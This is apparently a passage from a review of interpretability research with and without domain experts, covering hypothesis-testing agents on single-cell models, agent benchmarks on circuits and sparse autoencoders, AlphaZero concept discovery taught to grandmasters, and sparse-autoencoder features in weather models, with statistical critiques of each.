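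None of these comparisons tests subject experts against an automated pipeline. DECODE comes closest, but its specialists' expertise was in sparse autoencoders, and most of the features concerned ordinary text. A direct test could give microbiologists and a pipeline the same layer of Evo 2 and the same amount of time, then score both on how well they predict the effects of interventions that neither has seen. The test would also have to record which databases the pipeline used. If the pipeline's labels came from entries curated by biologists, as the Stack Exchange tags came from users, the test would be comparing two ways of using expert knowledge.

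## AI agents that choose the analyses themselves

An interpretability agent uses the result of one experiment to choose the next, as a researcher would, whereas an automated labelling pipeline applies the same steps to every feature. The agent can therefore test far more ideas than a person has time for, but a language model makes many of the choices that experts made in the earlier sections.

### A loop of two agents

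In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used two agents to study scGPT and Geneformer, networks trained separately on gene activity in single cells. One agent, the executor, took a hypothesis, wrote and ran code to test it, and reported the result. The other, the brainstormer, read the results of all earlier rounds and proposed two to four new hypotheses. Both agents ran on OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Over 52 rounds, the agents tested 141 hypotheses about how the networks arrange genes.

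The agents worked on activations that had already been extracted using cells from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human cells. One set of cells came from immune tissue and two came from lungs. Averaging a gene's activations over many cells gave one point per gene in each layer. To judge whether an arrangement of these points was biologically meaningful, the agents used databases in which biologists have recorded which genes regulate which. A typical hypothesis was that a gene lies closer to the genes it regulates than to other genes, by some measure of distance.

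The published breakdown by subject covers 111 of the 141 hypotheses, because the other 30 concerned methods rather than biology. About 27 of the 111 were positive under the main null model, 21 were inconclusive and 63 were negative. Fewer than 15 survived the strictest audit. The same paper also tallies all 141 hypotheses, with about 40 at least leaning positive, 30 inconclusive and 70 negative.

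One positive result was that the two networks arrange genes similarly. After canonical correlation analysis aligned the two sets of points, the nearest Geneformer point to a scGPT gene was the same gene 72% of the time. Yet 19 other methods failed to match individual genes reliably, and Kendiukhov concluded that the networks agree on the overall shape but not on where each gene goes. Canonical correlation analysis has an advantage because it uses a list of known matches to compute its alignment, so the 72% doesn't show that anyone could match the genes without one.

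### How loops disappeared under a harder test

Some of the first hypotheses were about loops, meaning rings of genes. Gene regulation contains feedback cycles, so a biologist might hope to see them reflected in the activations.

The agents measured loops with persistent homology. This method connects every pair of points within a given distance of each other, fills in every triangle whose three sides are connected, and gradually increases the distance. Suppose four points form a square with sides of length 1. At distance 1, the sides connect and enclose a hole. At about 1.41, the diagonals connect too and the triangles fill the hole, so the loop has a lifetime of about 0.41. Adding up the lifetimes of all the loops gives a score for the whole layer.

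A score like this means little without a null model, and Kendiukhov used several.

| Null model | What it shuffles | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | each coordinate's values among the genes | the set of values in each coordinate |
| Label permutation | which gene pairs count as regulatory | the number of regulatory pairs |
| Rewiring | links between neighbouring genes | each gene's number of links |
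| Coexpression matching | regulatory labels, but only among similar pairs | the link between coexpression and closeness |

Under the feature shuffle, scGPT had significantly more loops than chance in 11 of 12 layers for the first lung dataset and in all 12 for the other two. This test is easy to pass, for the same reason that almost any PCA arc looks remarkable compared with shuffled coordinates.

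For the rewiring test, the agents linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12, and then rearranged the links. Rewiring usually replaces links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, which leaves every gene with as many links as before. The loops were significant in 0 of 24 tests against the rewired graphs. Kendiukhov concluded that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours and do not reflect a deeper property of the space.

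The rewiring test may be too strict. Two neighbours of a gene are often neighbours of each other, so the original graph is full of triangles, which fill in holes. Random swaps break up most of these triangles, so a rewired graph tends to have more open loops than the original. Real loops could then fail to stand out even if they had a biological meaning. The two tests show that the genes are not scattered at random, but they don't show whether the loops are related to feedback.

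The coexpression test depends the most on biology. Coexpressed genes are active in the same cells, and they tend to lie close together in the activations whether or not one regulates the other. The agents therefore sorted gene pairs into 25 groups by coexpression and number of links, and shuffled the regulatory labels only within each group. A measure based on random walks between neighbouring genes had distinguished regulatory pairs better than straight-line distance did, by 0.017 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With this shuffling, the advantage fell to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

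In the strictest audit, a result had to beat all the null models at once. The agents took the 95th percentile of the scores under each null model and subtracted the highest of these from the real score. This margin averaged 0.012 for immune tissue, −0.008 for the first lung dataset and −0.023 for the second. Kendiukhov suggests that the signal may have survived only in immune tissue either because immune cells have more sharply separated programs of gene regulation or because biologists have recorded immune regulation more completely. An immunologist could help decide between these explanations by checking whether the failures in lung tissue involve little-studied genes.

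### More biology, weaker evidence

The most robust finding came from combining the network's activations with TRRUST, a database that records whether a regulator activates or represses each of its targets. The agents grouped the genes into clusters of neighbours and checked whether a pair's placement fitted the recorded signs. This improved detection of regulatory pairs by 0.094 over the best purely geometric measure and beat the null models in every group of tests. Some of the improvement may come from the database itself, since knowing part of what biologists have recorded about a gene helps to predict the rest. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because the null models included shuffled signs.

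The agents then added more biological annotations, such as known protein interactions and shared functions. The improvement rose to as much as 0.134, but the share of test groups that beat the null models fell from all to fewer than half, then to two of nine, and finally to none. The new annotations were correlated with properties that the null models preserved, so scores on the shuffled data rose too. Judged by raw scores alone, each annotation would have seemed to strengthen the finding.

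*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a companion study, screened 183 hypotheses about scGPT in 63 rounds. Its main result was that the direction of greatest variation in the last layer separates genes for secreted proteins from genes for proteins that stay inside the cell. Two three-dimensional subspaces also seemed to reflect which genes regulate which, but when the study corrected for coexpression, one of them no longer showed this signal in any of the 12 layers.

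The study's interpretation is less careful in places. Genes for mitochondrial proteins stood out in layers 2 to 4, and genes for proteins in the endoplasmic reticulum (ER) stood out increasingly in later layers. The paper describes the order from mitochondria to the ER to the outside of the cell as the secretory pathway, the route by which a cell exports proteins. But mitochondria are not on that route, which starts at the ER and usually continues through the Golgi apparatus. Genes for proteins outside the cell also do not come last, because they stood out in every layer. No null model would have caught this mistake, because it is in the interpretation of the numbers, but a cell biologist would see it at once.

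### What a wide search costs

Suppose that all 141 hypotheses in the first screen were false and the agents tested each one once at the usual threshold of 0.05. They would get about 7 false positives on average (141 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one would be over 99.9%. An expert who tests a single false hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive. To bring the chance for the whole screen down to about 5%, the agents could divide the threshold by the number of tests, as described earlier. This Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.05/141, or about 0.00035.

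With this stricter threshold, an analyst needs only about 2.9 times as much data to have the same 80% chance of detecting the same effect in a standard one-sided test, even though the search covers 141 times as many hypotheses.

The threshold also requires many more shuffled copies. With 20 copies, as in the test for loops, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Combining three independent runs that each reach this limit gives about 0.006, still far above the threshold. A single test would need 2,819 copies to reach 0.00035. Kendiukhov instead used harder null models and repeated the tests across tissues and gene sets, which also protects against confounds that a small p-value can't rule out.

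The real number of tests is hard to state. The hypothesis about loops alone involved 36 tests (12 layers on each of three datasets), while some later hypotheses were small variations on earlier ones. The brainstormer also read the results for all three datasets before proposing new ideas, so by the last round none of the datasets was fresh. A finding from such an adaptive search needs a final test on data that the search has never used.

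Experts' advantage is that a larger share of the hypotheses they test may be true. Suppose that 10 of the 141 hypotheses are true and that each test detects a true one 80% of the time. At a threshold of 0.05, the search produces 8 true positives and about 6.6 false ones on average, so 45% of its positive results are wrong. If 100 experts instead test one hypothesis each, and half of those hypotheses are true, the same tests produce 40 true positives and 2.5 false ones on average, so 6% of the positive results are wrong.

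These figures assume that the expert tests only one hypothesis. Someone who looks at 30 plots, picks the most interesting pattern and tests it on the same data has also searched widely, but without counting the attempts. The loop at least records every attempt, including the 70 or so that failed.

### Finding the path of blood development

In Kendiukhov's study of blood development, agents and a person divided the work. Blood cells start as stem cells and mature along several branches into types such as red cells and lymphocytes. The goal was to find a low-dimensional shape in scGPT that follows this process, much as Goodfire had looked for the tree of life in Evo 2.

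In the first phase, one agent tested candidate shapes and another tried to reject them. They varied the biological process, the part of the network and the method of fitting. Each candidate had to pass gates fixed in advance:

- a trustworthiness of at least 0.80, which measures how well a projection preserves near neighbours
- a correlation of at least 0.20 between predicted and known distances, on held-out points, donors and branches
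- a p-value of at most 0.001 in a permutation test

The agents rejected dozens of candidates before finding one, number 65, that passed every gate, with a p-value of 0.0005. That result would also have passed a Bonferroni correction for 65 separate tests, which sets the threshold at about 0.0008. A paired candidate that used the same procedure for a different biological process failed.

From then on, the author designed the experiments and interpreted the results. People had also supplied two essential parts of the first phase. The idea of looking for a shape that matches known biological distances came from the Evo 2 study. The distances came from a curated ontology of blood-cell stages, which gives the number of developmental steps between two cell types. Without the ontology, the agents could have found a curved shape but could not have recognised it as blood development.

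The next step was to test whether the shape appeared in other data. Each point in these tests was an average over cells of one type from one donor and tissue.

| Data | Trustworthiness | Random points held out | Donors held out | Branches held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original immune cells | 0.979 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
| Other cells from the same atlas | 0.985 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.453 |
| Independent lung data | 0.617 | 0.236 | 0.687 | 0.058 |

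The lung data failed two of the gates. With whole branches held out, the correlation was close to zero, so the projection could not place a kind of cell it had not been fitted to. But the lung data had the highest correlation of all when only donors were held out, so an analyst who had chosen only that test would have reported the lung as the best confirmation. The projection did better, without refitting, on another independent set of immune cells from seven groups of donors. Its trustworthiness there was 0.993, and its correlation with the known distances was 0.50.

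Kendiukhov then turned the projection into a stand-alone tool and compared it with established methods for analysing single cells. The table shows results for the version trained on individual cells. The first row is a rank correlation that ignores direction, and the next two rows use the scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Task | Extracted tool | Best established method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells by stage of development | 0.439 | 0.331 |
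| Telling two kinds of T cell apart | 0.867 | 0.849 |
| Telling monocytes from macrophages | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Naming the branch, balanced accuracy | 0.828 | 0.826 |
| Naming the branch, macro-F1 | 0.584 | 0.621 |
| Naming the stage, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | 0.567 |
| Naming the stage, macro-F1 | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The extracted tool most clearly outperforms other methods at ordering cells, but the comparison favours it. The benchmark takes the correct order from the same ontology that supplied the tool's training distances, while methods such as PCA never use that ontology. Although the test cells were new, the tool had already learned how the benchmark defines development. The p-values are also too low, because the 88 test splits reused only 15 donors.

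In a fairer comparison, where both methods had labels, a small neural network trained directly on gene activity was better at naming stages (0.504 against 0.468), while the extracted tool was better at telling the two kinds of T cell apart (0.856 against 0.828). scGPT therefore seems to help distinguish closely related cell types, but it doesn't seem to have a general advantage over the raw data.

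### Agents and circuits that people have already explained

There are no known correct answers for scGPT to check an agent's findings against, so researchers have mostly measured how well agents do this kind of work on small circuits in language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) chose six published circuit analyses and gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit. The agent had to work out what each component does. In every round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, such as copying activations between two sentences it had designed. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

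For comparison, the researchers ran a fixed set of experiments and had the same language model explain the results in a single pass. Another language model then judged whether each explanation matched the published one. The agent did no better overall than the single pass.

The published answers are a poor test of whether choosing experiments helps, so this result does not show that it is useless. An agent gains little from a good experiment if it can already recall or guess the answer. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for naming who receives something, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments, evidently because it had learned them from published work. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible answer from the task alone.

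To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence, although memory may have helped it stay accurate when a moderate share of the results was shuffled.

Some of the expert labels were also doubtful. One published analysis described a component as attending to the previous word or part of a word. On 150 ordinary texts, that position received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported the component's behavior accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

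Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between them. For each head, let a be its average distance to heads in its own group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

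A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6. A negative score means that a head resembles another group more than its own. The table gives the average score for each way of grouping the heads.

| Circuit | Experts | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Naming the recipient, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.24 |
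| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The experts' groups beat the agent's average run on all five circuits, though only slightly on coloured objects. The agent's best run beat the experts on three of them. Picking the best run is another wide search, but the measure can be used to choose between runs without an answer key.

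### Circuits with a known answer

Memorised answers are less of a problem if the circuits are new. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks whose workings are known because researchers trained them to follow short computer programs for tasks such as counting letters or sorting a list. The circuits have 163 components in total.

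The agent HYVE observes a component, proposes what it does and then designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times. Finally, it assigns the component one of five roles, such as combining two signals or detecting a property of a single token.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HYVE assigned the right role to 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Its written explanations were weaker, scoring 0.59 out of 1 with the best language model for this part, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

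On a sample of 17 components, nearly all of the stronger language models' hypotheses followed from what they had observed. Most failures came later, in validation. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, with an average rating of 1.71 out of 2, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time. Claude's code ran without errors 93% of the time, but its tests averaged only 1.24, often because they checked just part of the hypothesis.

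The researchers also let Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, choose how to analyze 31 of the circuits. It identified the overall task as often as HYVE did, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 cases it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A user could not have told from the final explanations alone which of these approaches it had taken.

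Results on artificial circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini, which had written the best explanations for the artificial circuits, explained only one. It often mistook a component whose activity was correlated with the answer for one that helped produce it, an error that interventions are meant to prevent.

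### Searching a dictionary for one concept

Other agent tests use sparse autoencoders. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The agent has to choose its own inputs by writing test sentences, which might include a sentence in Portuguese, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal.

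Some agents chose their test inputs well. When Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, one candidate was strongly active on sentences about cats. The agent then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that the feature was active on those too, and rejected it because it detected the letters "cat". But the same agent misread a simple result when looking for a feature for Portuguese. It chose one that was more active on the English translation of its test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese sentence itself (3.81).

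The overall score is an average of three measures, and the reference is a feature that experts had picked out beforehand.

| Measure | Expert reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features | 100.0 | 75.4 |
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 98.9 | 92.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 |
| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 |

A different agent led on each of the three measures, and Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had the highest overall score. It tested fewer than half as many features as Claude Opus 5, which scored almost as high.

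The gap in steering is partly due to the rules. The agents could measure how active a feature was on their texts but could not try steering with it before submitting their choice, while some of the expert features came from public collections of features for steering. The prominence score also compares each feature with the experts' choice, which gets 100 by definition. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature, but it scored only 64.2 overall because it was less active than many other features.

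Giving agents better tools for looking inside a network has not yet helped much. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave interpretability agents no clear gains. Agents can also investigate a model through its outputs alone.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

The strongest evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from outside interpretability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared language models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research. Each person or model only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Every participant, human or model, had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

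The main measure is

compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

for the same score. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the result is 2. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt on each served as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

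Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret so that future models can't train on them. The kinds of problem they name include selecting training data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and defending against hostile prompts, but not interpretability.

The result may transfer poorly to interpretability because each problem came with a quick and reliable score. An agent could try something, see whether the score improved and continue from there, but an analyst trying to find out what a direction in Evo 2 represents has no such score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

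The experts were also better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Without such repeats, a search through hundreds of directions and layers would produce many false discoveries.

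The researchers classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions.

Models do less well when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' preferences with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, but only after discussing their disagreements and setting aside the judgments they were less sure of.

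## Expert judgement on concepts that a machine has found

After a wide search, someone has to decide which results deserve attention. The same is true when a method that works without labels extracts directions or features from a network, because most of them have no name. Experts may sort these candidates, name them, test them or even learn from them.

Chess suits this kind of work because people have written about it for centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing only against itself. It never saw a human game, so any human concepts in its network must have come from chess itself.

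### What AlphaZero has in common with chess players

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, began with concepts that players already have. AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an expected result. The study examined only this network, not the separate search that uses it to look ahead. Each concept was a function that computed a number or a yes-or-no answer from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose makers had written their own knowledge into it, and the researchers wrote 116 more.

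They trained a sparse linear probe for each concept in each layer, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during training. The probes used up to 100,000 positions from human games. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it increased through the layers up to about layer 10 of 20, where it levelled off. Probes on the raw input or on the untrained network did poorly on these concepts, so the trained network must compute much of the information itself.

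The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's evaluation of a position. Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 steps, but king safety and mobility did so only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the study, assessed the same development from games alone, before seeing the other results. He compared versions of AlphaZero using 100 games from each pairing.

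| Training steps of the two versions | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | the later version has a solid grasp of what pieces are worth |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | the later version understands king safety better in unbalanced positions |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | the later version judges much better which attacks will succeed |

The expert's order matches the order in which the concepts gained weight. This is useful support because he worked from moves rather than from the activations used for probing. But people also learn the value of the pieces before the finer points of king safety, so a chess teacher might have guessed the order without seeing a game.

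Chess knowledge also helped explain some of the probes' errors. One probe predicted Stockfish's total score for a position. In all 12 extreme errors that were too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead because its search can stop halfway through an exchange, while Stockfish has other code that follows exchanges further. If so, the probe's errors reflect a difference between the two programs rather than a gap in what AlphaZero represents.

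The study then reversed the order of work. Nonnegative matrix factorisation approximates a table of activations Z, with one activation per row, as

Z ≈ AF

where no entry of A or F is negative. Each row of F is a pattern of activation, called a factor, and A lists how much of each factor goes into each activation. The method needs no chess concepts. Some of the factors made sense to people, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. The probes had also stopped improving in those layers, or had become less accurate. The later layers may therefore contain concepts that players lack, or they may simply be choosing a move.

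### Searching for concepts that players lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. The different choices probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

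For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of an inferior line. The researchers looked for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. The two sides of the constraint must differ by some margin, because otherwise v = 0 would always be the answer.

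Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 1) and then (3, 1), and the inferior line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 2). The differences are (1, 0) and (2, −1). With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0), so the candidate concept is whatever the first number measures. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several inferior lines that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

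The researchers chose the layers by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main body, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those for the human games 7,857. The layer that produces the move probabilities showed a similar difference. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is weak, because AlphaZero may simply reach kinds of position that people rarely play.

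Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was teachability. For each concept, they collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfy its constraints. They then chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

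The first student learned more. In 50 passes over a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But it also improved more than the second student on random positions. It therefore seems to have learned some general chess from the prototypes, so the test doesn't fully isolate the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

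The second filter was novelty, measured as

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

The vectors uᵢ are directions that describe the activations for human games, and the wᵢ do the same for AlphaZero's games. Each minimum is the error left after the best reconstruction of v. The score is positive when AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

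A vector is "novel" here if the activations for grandmasters' games describe it less well than those for AlphaZero's games. This test is objective, and the researchers don't have to decide whether a chess idea is really new, which players could dispute. But the test may favour classing vectors as novel, because the researchers derived them from AlphaZero's games.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the concepts had no names or descriptions.

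| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors from zero, but a standard error that small is impossible for these counts. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight above zero and two below, have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts on which results changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of the ten would change in the same direction about 11%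 of the time.

The experiment also had no grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, a control the researchers had used for the networks. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or just that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. The researchers mention the second possibility and reply that players of this strength look for unusual ideas anyway. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so the results don't show whether a concept was easy or the player learned quickly.

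An answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and AlphaZero can assign very different probabilities to equally good moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, where many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. A grandmaster who finds a good alternative to AlphaZero's move would lose a point in this kind of test.

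The puzzles are better evidence that there was something to learn. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The only difference was that one black pawn had moved one square, which weakened Black's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, whereas without that pawn move the sacrifice would have lost. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas, but solved two of four puzzles on this concept after studying the examples, up from none of four before.

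Provoking a weakness and sacrificing material are old ideas, but the grandmasters found the way AlphaZero combined them new and sometimes "not natural". The researchers tried to describe the concept and link it to known ones, such as space and recapture, but they concede that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The study shows that AlphaZero's plans can surprise the best players and suggests that these players can learn from the plans, but it doesn't establish that each vector corresponds to one idea.

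### Naming features in weather models

Concepts found in a weather model can be checked against the known physical laws of the atmosphere, a check that chess lacks. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on layer 8 of GraphCast, using four decades of weather data. The autoencoder produced candidate features, which the researchers then identified from maps and time series, whereas a meteorologist using the region-selection tool described earlier has to start by circling a region.

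Many of GraphCast's features rose and fell with the day or the year. This was poor evidence that the network had learned anything, because features from a copy with random weights did the same. The trained network's features did appear to follow weather patterns more closely, while the random copy's were mostly active in fixed regions. Some of the trained network's features followed the layout of the mesh of points on which GraphCast computes, which has no meteorological meaning.

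Two features tracked the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice over the year. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent, so it might have inferred the ice from other variables. The researchers stress that this is only a correlation. Anything that follows the seasons will also follow sea ice through the year, so a climate scientist would want to know whether the Arctic feature was also unusual in 2012, when summer ice reached a record low, but no one has checked this yet.

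The researchers had maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones, and they tested each feature separately as a cyclone detector. The best feature reached an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Cyclones are well known, so this was a rediscovery, but it was unclear how much of a cyclone the feature represents. It might respond only to rapidly rotating air, for example.

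To find out, the researchers multiplied the feature's activity by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. More activity gave a stronger storm and less gave a weaker one. They then checked whether the altered storm was physically possible. Around the eye of a real hurricane, the wind and the pressure are approximately related by

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here r is the distance from the eye, Z is the height at which the air reaches a given pressure, v is the wind speed around the eye, g is gravitational acceleration, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation. For moderate changes, wind speeds calculated from the altered pressure matched the altered winds. At a factor of 1.5, the storm grew out of control.

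This is much better evidence than a map, because someone who only wanted to see a stronger storm would not have thought to check the balance. But, as the researchers recognise, the later layers of GraphCast may restore the balance after almost any disturbance. Amplifying an unrelated feature near the storm and running the same check would help to show whether they do.

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) applied a different kind of sparse autoencoder to another weather model, SONNY. Cheon ranked features by how concentrated their activity was on the map, without using any climate labels. One feature was active over western Europe and peaked on 27 June 2019, during a record heatwave. Another peaked over the western Pacific on the day Typhoon Mangkhut was a Category 5 storm. Changing individual features altered temperature forecasts by up to 3 degrees, mostly in the expected regions.

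Both names come from matching a feature to a famous event. There were 975 active features and 51 test days, so if the features' peaks were spread evenly, about 19 would fall on any given day. One of those could easily lie over the right region by luck. A stronger test would be to name the feature from one heatwave and then predict when it will be active in other years.

### Sorting cyclone features by chosen attributes

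In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether GraphCast has a single internal cyclone detector, as finding one feature that follows cyclones may suggest. For 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, they compared every feature with each cyclone's position, intensity and spatial pattern of air pressure. They had to define each attribute in a way that suits cyclones. For position, they used the area where winds reach at least 34 knots. For pressure, they subtracted the normal value for the place and season, since a low reading means little where pressure is always low.

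They then measured how widely each attribute was spread over the features:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score for the attribute. If one feature has the whole score, N is 1, and if four features share it equally, N is 4. In layer 8, N was 18.5 for position and 59.5 for the pressure pattern. The part that the two attributes shared was concentrated in about four features.

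For intensity, N was 703, which probably overstates the spread. A feature scores higher when its activity is close to the storm's intensity after both are rescaled, so a feature that stays near a typical value would do fairly well even if it never responded to changes in the storm.

The researchers repeated the analysis with five separately trained autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers. In layer 8, the best feature for position led the second-best by 0.308 in one autoencoder and by only 0.027 in another, on the same F1 scale. An analyst would have reported "the cyclone feature" from the first autoencoder but found two about equally good ones in the second. The broader result, that several features jointly represent a cyclone and some of them reflect both position and pressure, held in all five.

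For each layer, the researchers took the feature that best matched a cyclone's current position and compared its activity with the cyclone's position six hours later, the time GraphCast forecasts. From layer 8 onwards, the feature matched the later position better than the current one. The same shift occurred one layer later for the pressure pattern.

This agrees with a study that names no features. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) trained a linear map with an added constant to convert each layer's activations into the form that the model's last stage takes as input. That stage then turned them into ordinary weather maps. In GraphCast and two other models, the forecast improved step by step, with large-scale patterns changing first and small-scale ones later. A meteorologist can read these maps directly, without having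 to interpret a dictionary of features.

The shift in time is new information about GraphCast but not about cyclones. Liu and colleagues also point out that they started from attributes chosen in advance. This design would miss any way GraphCast divides up storms that meteorologists do not use. They show that features correspond to attributes, but establishing whether GraphCast relies on those features would require interventions.

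### Butterflies and biomarkers

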